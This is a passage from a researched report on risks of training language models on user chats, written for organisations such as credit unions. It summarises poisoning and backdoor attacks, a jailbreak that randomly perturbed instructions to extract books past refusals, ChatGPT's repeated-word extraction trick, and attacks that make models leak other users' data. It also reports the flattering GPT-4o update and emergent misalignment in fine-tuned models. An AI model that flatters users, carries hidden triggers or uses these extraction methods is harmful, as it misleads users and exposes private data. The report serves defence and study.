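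*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack closest to a real user's position. The attacker only submits prompts and needs no knowledge of the model. The prompts draw out toxic answers that the reward model scores highly, so training reinforces them. When these made up 1% of the prompts, the model's answers scored up to twice as high for toxicity if a trigger word was present. Chen and colleagues conclude that covert compromise may be inevitable wherever providers train on users' prompts. That goes further than their result, since 1% of a large provider's training prompts could be an enormous number, and twice a low toxicity score may still be low.

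### Attempts on deployed systems

The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up language from the people it talked to, and would also repeat anything a user wrote after the words "repeat after me". So some of the offensive posts involved no learning. Tay is weak evidence about today's chatbots, which don't change their parameters while talking to someone.

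Spam filters provide better evidence that people will poison a system on purpose if they benefit from it. In a 2008 laboratory study, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. An attacker could also target a victim and block particular emails.

Gmail has faced real attacks of this kind. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping to train the filter to let them through. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts succeeded.

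Spammers have a financial motive and can quickly see whether their messages get through. Someone trying to poison a language model may have to wait months for the next version, and may never find out whether the provider used their chats. The wait is shorter when a provider retrains its model frequently. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a chat model between January 2024 and September 2025. It released eight of them after the public launch on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta collected new conversations and used them to train the next version. The product also lets users create characters and write their descriptions and instructions, so an attacker could control more of the prompt than in an ordinary chat.

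Harmful feedback also occurs in ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a conversation from real chat logs in which a user responded positively after getting a model to break its safety rules. A provider that treated such praise as a sign of a good response would train its model to break those rules more often, whatever the user intended.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a commercial language model through private chats. User feedback contributed to the 2025 ChatGPT update that made the model excessively flattering, but no attacker was involved. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because providers don't publish the chats they train on, and an outsider who noticed a strange answer would struggle to trace it to particular conversations. But an attacker who wants to manipulate a credit union's chatbot has quicker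 options, such as prompt injection.

### How providers can defend themselves

**Sampling.** Providers of popular chatbots have far more conversations than they need, so they can train on a sample. Meta first filters conversations for privacy and safety. It then groups similar prompts, removes near-duplicates, and limits each character to 3% of the data. Nie and colleagues present these steps as ways to get varied, balanced data, not as protection against attackers. Removing near-duplicates would probably stop an attack that repeats the same coin-flip prompt a hundred times. The cap is less useful because it applies to characters, not accounts, and 3% is more than the roughly 1% that was enough in the false-news experiment.

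**Limits per account.** Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving a user's later reports less weight. He gives no measurements, but a rough calculation shows how much a limit could help. If the attacker needs n examples in the training set, the provider considers at most c per account and then samples a fraction p of them, the attacker needs about:

accounts = n / (c × p)

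With n = 100, c = 5 and p = 1%, the attacker needs 2,000 accounts. If the provider uses every eligible example, the attacker needs only 20. Bursztein also says that limits on accounts and internet addresses have helped create a black market in both, so a determined attacker could buy more.

**Filtering examples.** Poisoned examples are often unusual, so a model may predict them less accurately than normal ones. Wan and colleagues used this to filter their training data. Discarding the 6.3% of examples that the model predicted worst removed half of the poison. After retraining, the model misjudged 35.2% of the test texts, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3%. The result depended heavily on how long the model used for scoring had trained. Theirs had trained on the data twice. With one that had trained on it six times, they would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove the same amount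 of poison, because that model had learned the poisoned examples too.

**Filtering users.** Some of the clearest evidence for a defence comes from a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) summarises experiments on data from a mixture of helpful users and trolls, which a companion paper, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), covers in detail. The researchers checked whether each label agreed with what a model trained on other people's labels would predict, and gave each user a trust score based on all of that user's labels. When half the users were trolls, the trained model's error rate was:

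- 31% with no filtering;
- 23% after removing untrustworthy users;
- 19% after removing suspicious examples;
- 12% after removing both;
- 8% with perfect knowledge of who the trolls were.

With no trolls, removing both raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%. Looking at users helps because a troll usually misbehaves more than once. However, these experiments were about whether a message was safe, which honest users often agree on. When the question is about one credit union's loan policy, there may be no large group of users to compare against.

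*Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) estimates each user's rating habits instead of discarding suspicious data. The method worked even when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent, because someone who is reliably wrong still provides information. It worked less well when most users were trolls who answered at random. An attacker who lies about one topic and rates everything else honestly might evade both approaches.

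**Trusted raters.** Meta relies mainly on the judgments of trained annotators and gives users' reactions a secondary role. Nie and colleagues found that user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They tried five, including written feedback and thumbs-down reactions, but used only two to select training examples: predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. Giving users' reactions a secondary role should make false ratings much less powerful, although Nie and colleagues chose the design to deal with noise, not attackers. An honest annotator would still approve Wan and colleagues' poisoned examples because they are correctly labelled, and the design does not rule out RankPoison, which relies on a dishonest annotator.

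**Tests before release.** Bursztein suggests running the new model alongside the old one on the same traffic and requiring the new one to pass a fixed set of carefully chosen tests. General ability tests missed the poison in two of the studies above. In the fictional-animal experiment, Zephyr-7B's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed around 60% after the attack, and Wan and colleagues' poisoned models were as accurate as before on ordinary text. Tests are more useful when the provider can guess what an attacker might want. For example, the provider can check generated code for known security flaws, but it is unlikely to have a test for a false claim about one credit union.

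## Corruption of training data without an attacker

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who insures the savings at her credit union, and it wrongly names the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures banks. The National Credit Union Administration insures federal credit unions. She doesn't know this, finds the answer reassuring and clicks thumbs up. Someone who wanted to spread confusion about credit unions could have given the same answer the same rating. The provider's log would hold the same question, reply and rating in both cases, so training on it would have the same effect on the model.

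Her rating is an example of accidental corruption, which is damage to a model or its evaluation from training data that nobody meant to be harmful. It differs from poisoning only in intent, but intent affects which defences work. An attacker can change tactics to get past a filter, while users who make honest mistakes don't try to evade it. But these users are usually right, so a filter that looks for untrustworthy users would probably keep their mistakes. And if most users share a misconception, a filter that removes ratings out of line with the majority will remove the correct ones.

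### Ratings that reward flattery

The best-documented case at a large provider is an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

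OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user feedback contributed to the sycophancy. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

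Some invented numbers show how this can happen without a single dishonest rating. Say an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

honest answer = (1 − w) × 1.0 + w × 0.4 = 1 − 0.6w

flattering answer = (1 − w) × 0.7 + w × 0.9 = 0.7 + 0.2w

The flattering answer wins once w is above 0.375. Below that weight, the same ratings do no harm.

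OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effects of these changes from those of the new signal. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". User feedback therefore very likely contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

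The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged the results partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model trained to please users was likely to do well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update because users seemed to like it. It has since said it will add such tests and let problems of this kind block a launch.

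If a provider trained on ratings from a credit union's chatbot, they would probably push the model toward flattery. A member who asks to skip a loan payment and gets an accurate refusal may well click thumbs down. Filtering can't do much about this, because each rating is a true record of what somebody liked. The provider can give ratings less weight and test for flattery directly. A no-training term keeps the credit union's ratings out of training, but the credit union still gets a model shaped by other users' ratings.

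### Test questions that leak through use

Developers and customers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If the questions get into the training data, a model can score well because it has seen them before. For example, a model that can answer 70% of new questions and has memorised 20% of the test would be expected to score:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, or 76%

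The model may be no worse than before, but anyone who chooses it on the strength of that score has been misled.

Benchmarks usually leak because someone publishes them on the web, but researchers can also leak them by pasting test questions into a chatbot to evaluate it. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) collected 255 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first year after ChatGPT's release and found 212 of them relevant. In 90 of those (about 42%), the researchers had used ChatGPT's web interface, where OpenAI's policy allowed training on what they typed. Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. For more than half of the datasets, the researchers had entered over 95% of the questions in the part they used.

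These figures measure exposure and don't show that OpenAI trained on any of the questions. Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the researchers had opted out. When a paper didn't report how much of a dataset it used, they generally assumed all of it, which could make the total too high. But they left out everything sent through the API, which could make it too low, because OpenAI's policy before March 2023 allowed training on that too. They also cite earlier work in which, after updates, ChatGPT improved on benchmarks it had been exposed to. That is consistent with leakage, although the updates could have improved the model for other reasons.

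A provider would struggle to filter these questions out. Researchers wrap them in instructions, cut them short or alter the wording, so a search for exact matches will miss many of them. Some researchers also include the correct answers as examples, which makes the leak worse.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, tries to stop model providers from storing its unpublished tasks at all. To test a commercial model, it has to send some of these tasks through the provider's API, and its testing policy requires the provider to agree to zero data retention. ARC Prize still calls the tasks it sends "semi-private" and accepts that limited leakage may occur over time. It watches for this by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. It also releases a new version of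 the benchmark roughly every year.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The online discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes a statement in which Anthropic had already promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data. ARC Prize declined despite this promise because its rules don't allow a provider to keep the questions.

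Anthropic later let eligible business customers use Fable 5 without retention, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. This may have allowed ARC Prize to test the model after all. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3.

A suspiciously good score doesn't prove that questions leaked. After Anthropic's Opus 5 did much better on ARC-AGI-3 than earlier Claude models, The Decoder pointed out that the puzzle format was public by then. Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles without having the real ones.

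Business data could plausibly contribute to this problem, because organisations write their own tests. A health plan might compare models each year using 200 real questions from patients, with answers approved by its staff. If a provider trained on those questions, its next model could score higher without getting any better at answering new ones. The provider would have no way to recognise the questions as a test, since they look like ordinary requests. A no-training term helps here, provided staff don't paste the test into a personal account.

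### Model-written text that returns to training

Training models on the output of earlier models can cause what Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024 as model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) explains that each generation of models learns from text the previous one produced and gradually loses information about the original data.

Rare material is easily lost. Suppose one text in a thousand is about an unusual type of loan, and each new model trains on 1,000 texts written by the one before. Even if every model reproduces the proportions perfectly, the chance that none of the 1,000 texts mentions that loan is:

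0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

Once that happens, the next model has no examples of the loan to learn from, and neither do any of its successors.

This set-up is extreme because each generation discards the real data and trains only on synthetic text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares it with a more realistic one, in which developers keep the old data and add the new synthetic text to it. The paper uses linear regression, a simple statistical model whose error can be calculated exactly. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations when synthetic data replaces the old data, but stays below a fixed limit when the data accumulates.

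The difference comes from the weight of the newest text. If every round adds the same amount of data, only a tenth of the total is new in the tenth round. In the linear model, the extra error from each round shrinks with the square of the round number, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 1.65. The error therefore stays below 1.65 times that of the first model, however many rounds follow. Later models are still worse than the first, so synthetic text can do harm without causing collapse in this sense.

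*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* summarises other work which found that models can also avoid collapse if only a small proportion of their training data is synthetic. Providers such as Anthropic use synthetic data on purpose. Model-written text is therefore a problem mainly when it displaces real data or nobody has checked it.

Business conversations contain a lot of model-written text, because the model writes half of each exchange. One organisation's logs are unlikely to cause model collapse, since they would be a tiny part of a large training set and would include real messages from members. Repeated mistakes are a more realistic worry. If a credit union's chatbot gives 3,000 members the wrong late fee, the logs will contain 3,000 fluent, confident statements of that fee.

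Model-written text is easier to filter out of chat logs than out of the open web. The provider's logs record which messages the model wrote, so the provider can leave out those replies, remove repeated ones, or have someone check them before training. Model-written text is harder to spot in the user's messages, for instance when a user pastes in a letter that another chatbot drafted.

### Narrow bad examples that change behaviour broadly

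A model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour can start behaving badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling users about them. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026) of the version published in *Nature* that January, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humanity.

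*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two comparisons that suggest the flawed code wasn't the whole cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. One explanation is that training pushed the model towards a general tendency to harm the user, which is simpler to learn than a habit confined to code.

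The researchers chose only bad examples. A provider's real training data would contain far more good examples than bad ones, whether the bad ones got there by accident or through poisoning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this mixing in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on different mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the same unrelated questions with and without instructions to format the answer as Python code. They added these instructions to make the requests look a little like the bad training examples.

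| Test | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual questions, at every mixture up to 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Code-style instructions, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Code-style instructions, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Mixing in good data made the models look safe in the usual tests, but they still behaved badly in contexts that resembled the bad data. Some of this behaviour remained even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. The same thing happened with harmful recipes. GPT-4o was trained on a set in which 20% of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip.

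Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After GPT-4o was trained on 10,000 ordinary conversations, its rate of misaligned answers with the code-style instructions fell to 0.41%. Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment that one of the original comparisons had missed. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question was presented as class material. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

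Data other than code can also do this. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter open model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Training on only a random 5% of the examples, or about 295, had roughly the same effect, while 1% was too few. The choice of examples also mattered, since one selection of 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another only 20%.

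The format of the data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing how the training prompts were presented, without changing their content, could greatly alter the effect. Earlier work had found that bad medical, financial and sports advice caused more misalignment than insecure code. All three advice datasets consist of people asking for advice, as people often do with a health plan's or credit union's chatbot.

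But ordinary business data is unlikely to cause emergent misalignment in a provider's main models. In the experiments, the bad examples were all bad in the same way and made up a substantial share of the fine-tuning data. A credit union's mistakes are mostly scattered among correct answers, and many are innocent, such as quoting a fee that was right last year. Business data would be a more plausible cause if a faulty system produced thousands of similar harmful replies and the provider trained on them without checking.

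Providers can remove a lot of openly harmful material. Paulo and colleagues tested WildGuard, an existing model for detecting harmful text, on an even mixture of good and bad advice. It would rate a randomly chosen bad example as more harmful than a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time. It would probably do much worse with advice that is wrong only under one lender's rules. Tests before release can also help, but given Dubiński and colleagues' results, they should include questions that resemble the provider's own training data.

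An organisation that fine-tunes a private model on its past replies runs a greater risk than the provider, because its dataset is small and any repeated fault makes up a larger share of it. A no-training term doesn't help, because the organisation chose the training data itself.

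## Why organisations keep member data out of provider training

The usual reason for a no-training term is confidentiality. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models memorise some of the text they train on.
2. Other people can extract memorised text.
3. Nobody can reliably remove it from a trained model.
4. Data that must stay confidential should therefore not enter training.

Researchers have shown repeatedly that models memorise training text and that outsiders can extract it. They are less sure how often this happens to text that appears only once in the training data, as most of a credit union's conversations would. A no-training term does much less to protect against poisoned models than against this kind of extraction.

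### How much text models memorise

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. A passage of training text is extractable if someone who has never seen the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce the passage word for word. It is discoverable if the model produces it when given the words that come just before it in the training data.

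Discoverable memorisation is easier to measure, because a researcher only has to feed in the start of a known text and see how the model continues it. According to Nasr and colleagues, earlier tests with prompts of about 50 tokens found that many models had memorised roughly 1% of their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives a wider range of 0.1% to 10%, and notes that these are averages for particular models, datasets and methods.

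A credit union can't apply these averages to its own chats, because a model is much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages. One page in its training data listed links to Reddit, some of them many times. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could reproduce every link that appeared at least 33 times, but none of those the paper lists with 17 or fewer appearances. Training went over the dataset about 12 times, so the model processed a link with 33 appearances roughly 400 times.

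*Hubble* (2025) measured the effect of repetition more directly by inserting sensitive text into training data at different frequencies. Memorisation rose with the number of repeats and the size of the model. It fell when the training set was larger, which diluted the sensitive text, and when that text came early in training. A provider that fine-tunes on conversations uses a small dataset late in training, so conversations are probably at more risk in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

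Some reports of memorisation are exaggerated. A chatbot will repeat almost any text a user puts in the prompt, so *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should repeat memorisation tests on comparable text the model never trained on. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined strings a common test had flagged as memorised. It found no sensitive personal information in them, and most were so predictable that a model trained on entirely different data could produce them.

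Models memorise real personal details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model whose training data included the published emails of the energy company Enron. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with a blank email header. On average, its replies contained 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron data. They excluded other addresses because a model asked for an email address usually makes up a plausible one.

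### How people extract memorised text

In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 passages with the model. They then looked for passages to which GPT-2 assigned an unusually high probability compared with another measure, such as a smaller model's probability, because a high probability from GPT-2 alone could just mean that the text was simple or repetitive. They checked 1,800 candidates by hand and found 604 memorised passages, 16 of which contained private individuals' contact details.

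In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, although its chat training had seemed to prevent this. The model almost never produced recognisable training text when they prompted it to continue random snippets. They then prompted it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it sometimes switched to other text, a small part of which was copied from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages with $200 of queries. They also checked 15,000 of the model's outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

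The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing the trick. It worked only on that model, but it showed that a model can pass ordinary tests for leakage and still hold a lot of memorised text.

More recent commercial models can also reproduce long passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused until the researchers used a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. Theirs randomly changed letters and word order in the instruction until one version worked. The best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

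| Model | Did it need a jailbreak? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, after 258 attempts | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes, after 5,179 attempts | 4.0% |

A famous novel is close to a worst case for memorisation, because people quote and copy it all over the web. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less. The results show that refusals are a weak barrier once a model has memorised something, but they are little evidence of whether it would memorise one person's loan application.

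A study of fine-tuning comes closer to that case. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and added follow-up requests containing made-up personal details. For example, a patient might ask for help with an email to a doctor. They fine-tuned several models on these conversations, then played an attacker who knows a person's name and wants their other details. The attacker could see the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, and used these probabilities to make a ranked list of 50 guesses.

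Some guesses succeed without any leak, because many email addresses contain the owner's name. The researchers therefore ran the same attack on each model before fine-tuning. The results for the medical conversations were:

| Model and detail | Correct answer among 50 guesses, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, city | 11.1% | 15.7% |
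| Gemini 2.5 Flash, email address | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, city | 2.9% | 8.1% |

Dates of birth almost never leaked. An attacker who knew only a patient's name would usually fail, and even if one of the 50 guesses was right, would still have to work out which one. The test also made leakage easier in some ways, since many of the details appeared in several conversations and always in the assistant's replies. But larger models leaked more. When the attacker also had a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning raised the chance of finding the email address in the first five guesses by 4.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points for one twice its size.

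### Poisoning that makes other people's data leak

An attacker who can add to a model's training data can also make the model leak more of it. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) hid a six-digit number in a language model's training data and counted how many guesses an attacker needed to find it. With a million possible numbers, someone guessing at random would need about 500,000 tries. Using the model, the attacker typically needed 9,018. After the researchers added 64 poisoned sentences to the training data, the attacker needed 230.

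They measure this kind of leak as exposure, in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(position of the true value in the attacker's list)

Each extra bit halves the number of guesses. In this experiment, poisoning raised the typical exposure from about 6.8 bits to 12.1.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a particular person's record. Suppose the training data contains "SSN number for Alice is" followed by Alice's real Social Security number. The attacker doesn't know the number but can guess the wording, and submits many versions with random wrong numbers, each with a few carefully chosen tokens in front. Because of these tokens, ordinary training on each version makes its wrong number less likely when the model later sees the same wording without them. Meanwhile, training on the real record makes the true number more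 likely, so it stands out from all the similar ones.

With 100 poisoned examples, the probability that GPT-2 Small would give the true number rose from 0.003 to 0.44. If p is that probability and an attacker asks N times, the chance of seeing the number at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Five tries would therefore reveal the number about 94% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the poison.

This attack would be hard to carry out against a commercial provider. The attacker needs to know roughly how the record is worded and must design the poison on a model with a matching architecture. Al Mamun and colleagues also trained their models on the data 20 times. The amount of poison mattered too, as 50 examples had little effect and 500 worked less well than 100.

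The most relevant attack for a provider that trains on chats needs no specific target. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested whether one user's contributions could make a model reveal other users' questions. The attacker contributes an ordinary question and answer, then adds a second exchange in which a user asks for a question on that topic and the assistant replies with the first question. After training on enough of these pairs, the model tends to answer such requests by reciting questions from its training data, including other users' questions.

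The researchers added 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 ordinary ones. In the model that leaked most, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. The attack was weaker when the attacker could only chat with the provider's model, which wrote the replies, and 100 poisoned examples then let the attacker recover 3.5%. Filtering didn't help much, because the poisoned examples look like normal questions and answers. The most accurate filter they tried caught 39% of them, and most of the examples it flagged were not poisoned.

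The questions in this experiment were maths and coding problems, so the leak was harmless. If the model had been trained on a health plan's conversations, the attacker would have recovered patients' questions. A no-training term prevents this even if the attacker poisons the model through a consumer account, because the model is never trained on the patients' questions.

### Cleaning data first, or deleting it later

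A provider could try to make conversations safe to train on instead of leaving them out. Furukawa and Oprea used Microsoft Presidio, a widely used tool, to replace personal details with placeholders. Presidio was better at finding email addresses than locations, and missed nearly half of the location mentions. It also mistook medicine doses for dates of birth. The cleaned data also made the model less useful. When medical requests required the model to use personal details the user had supplied, 36% of its replies contained placeholders instead.

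Another option is differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to hide the remaining influence. It offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but Carlini and colleagues note that it usually makes models less accurate, particularly on rare material. In Al Mamun and colleagues' experiments, it stopped the models from stating the secret numbers, but an attacker who could measure how well the model predicted each candidate number could still pick out the right one.

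If a provider has already trained on a member's record, the surest remedy is to train a new model without it, which is slow and expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that adjusts the existing model to stop producing the unwanted material while keeping its other abilities.

Models often still reveal information they were supposed to have unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) summarises studies in which researchers recovered such information by rephrasing a question, translating it or adding a jailbreak. Further training can also bring the information back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that this happens because current methods mainly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, and a little more training reverses those changes. Its method changes the minor patterns, which are harder to restore.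 The researchers tested it mostly on dangerous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks, so its effectiveness on one person's record is less clear.

Other new methods are also vulnerable to retraining on the forgotten material. In one test, *BLADE* (2026) reduced leakage of that material almost to zero, far below that of seven other methods. But both it and the next-best method became less effective when the researchers trained the model on the material again. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that resisted such retraining better than competing methods, but not as well as a model trained from scratch without the data.

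Tests that retrain a model on the forgotten data suggest that unlearning often hides information without fully removing it. They are an odd way to test confidentiality, because anyone who can run them already has the data, but a credit union still can't rely on unlearning to remove a member's account number.

### Conversations that a model sees only once

Most of the extraction results above involve repeated text. A member's message about her car loan might appear in a training set only once, and *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives good reasons to think a model would not memorise it. The paper examined rare text that a 6.9-billion-parameter model appeared to have memorised. Some of that text was more common in the training data than simple counting had suggested. In other cases, a version of the model saved before it had trained on the text could already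 produce it.

They also showed models new text once and measured how much of it the models could repeat. The 6.9-billion-parameter model repeated at most about 12 tokens when each training update contained 128 texts. They concluded that with the 1,024 texts per update used in pretraining, a model smaller than this one was extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary text after one exposure.

If a provider added the member's message to a huge pretraining set, the resulting model would probably never reproduce it. But a credit union shouldn't rely on this, for several reasons.

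A single conversation can produce many copies of the same text, because the chatbot's software resends the earlier messages and the member's records each time she writes. After ten exchanges, the provider's logs could contain her first message and her account details ten times. Four such conversations a year would produce 40 copies of her account details. A careful provider would remove most of these duplicates, but the credit union can't check whether it has. The provider might also train on the same fine-tuning dataset several times.

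Language models also memorise unusual text more easily. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained a model on 260,000 samples with all duplicates removed. The model could reproduce one of them, a sequence of Japanese words, from its first token alone. That sample appeared only once in the dataset, but the model may have seen it more than once, because developers often go over a dataset this small many times. In general, the model best memorised the samples with more rare words. Names, account numbers and odd personal circumstances are similarly rare.

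A model can also retain traces of a text that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which a model, after small changes to its parameters, reproduced complex text that it had been trained on once. An outsider can't make such changes to a commercial model, but the provider might make them by accident in later training.

Finally, a small risk per conversation adds up. Suppose a credit union's chatbot handles 120,000 conversations a year, and the chance that a model memorises any one of them is 1 in 100,000. If these chances are independent, the chance that it memorises at least one is:

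1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70, or 70%

The 1 in 100,000 is invented, and the true figure could be much lower. Someone would also have to find the memorised conversation. But nobody outside the provider can measure the real risk, and the credit union gets little in return for accepting it. That is reason enough to keep the conversations out of training, even though any one member would probably come to no harm.

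### Protecting members' data and protecting the model

A credit union can protect the confidentiality of its conversations by keeping them out of training, because a provider's model can't reveal conversations it never trained on. This does little to prevent poisoning, which can come from anyone's data. If the provider has a billion conversations it could train on, the credit union's 120,000 would be 0.012% of them, so leaving them out would hardly affect an attacker who can use the rest.

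The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; since updated to cover research up to May 2026) traces corrupted data through fine-tuning sets and document stores as well as pretraining. A credit union may have its own fine-tuning set and document store.

Suppose it has 200,000 members, 400 employees and a public chatbot. The chatbot looks up fees and loan rules in a document store. It runs on a private version of the provider's model, which the credit union fine-tuned on 5,000 of the past year's conversations. An attacker wants the chatbot to tell members to call a fraudster's phone number. The table covers the ways in which the attacker, or an honest mistake, could corrupt the chatbot or a later model:

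| Route | Does the no-training term close it? | What else the credit union needs |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes to the credit union's chatbot | Yes, for the provider's own training | Protection against prompt injection |
| The attacker uses a personal consumer account | No | Tests of each new model version; filtering by the provider |
| The attacker publishes text on the web | No | The same tests and filtering |
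| Bad examples enter the credit union's fine-tuning set | No | Review of the examples and a record of where each came from |
| Bad text enters the document store | No | Limits on who can edit it, approval of changes, and old versions to restore |
| Staff paste material into personal accounts | No | An approved business account and blocks on personal ones |

An attacker's messages to the public chatbot could still get into the credit union's own fine-tuning set, even though the provider won't train on them. The credit union picked 5,000 of the year's 120,000 conversations, or one in 24. If it picked them at random, an attacker would have to hold about 1,200 poisoned conversations, only 1% of the year's total, to get 50 into the set. The credit union should therefore have staff review the conversations before using them for training.

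The credit union can't stop an attacker from reaching the provider's training data through consumer accounts or the web, so it depends on the provider's filters. It can, however, write a fixed set of questions about its own phone numbers, fees and hardship policy, and refuse to switch to a new model version that gets them wrong. This test would probably miss a backdoor. A simpler way to block false phone numbers, wherever they came from, is for the chatbot's software to check every phone number in a reply against an approved list and block any that isn't on it.

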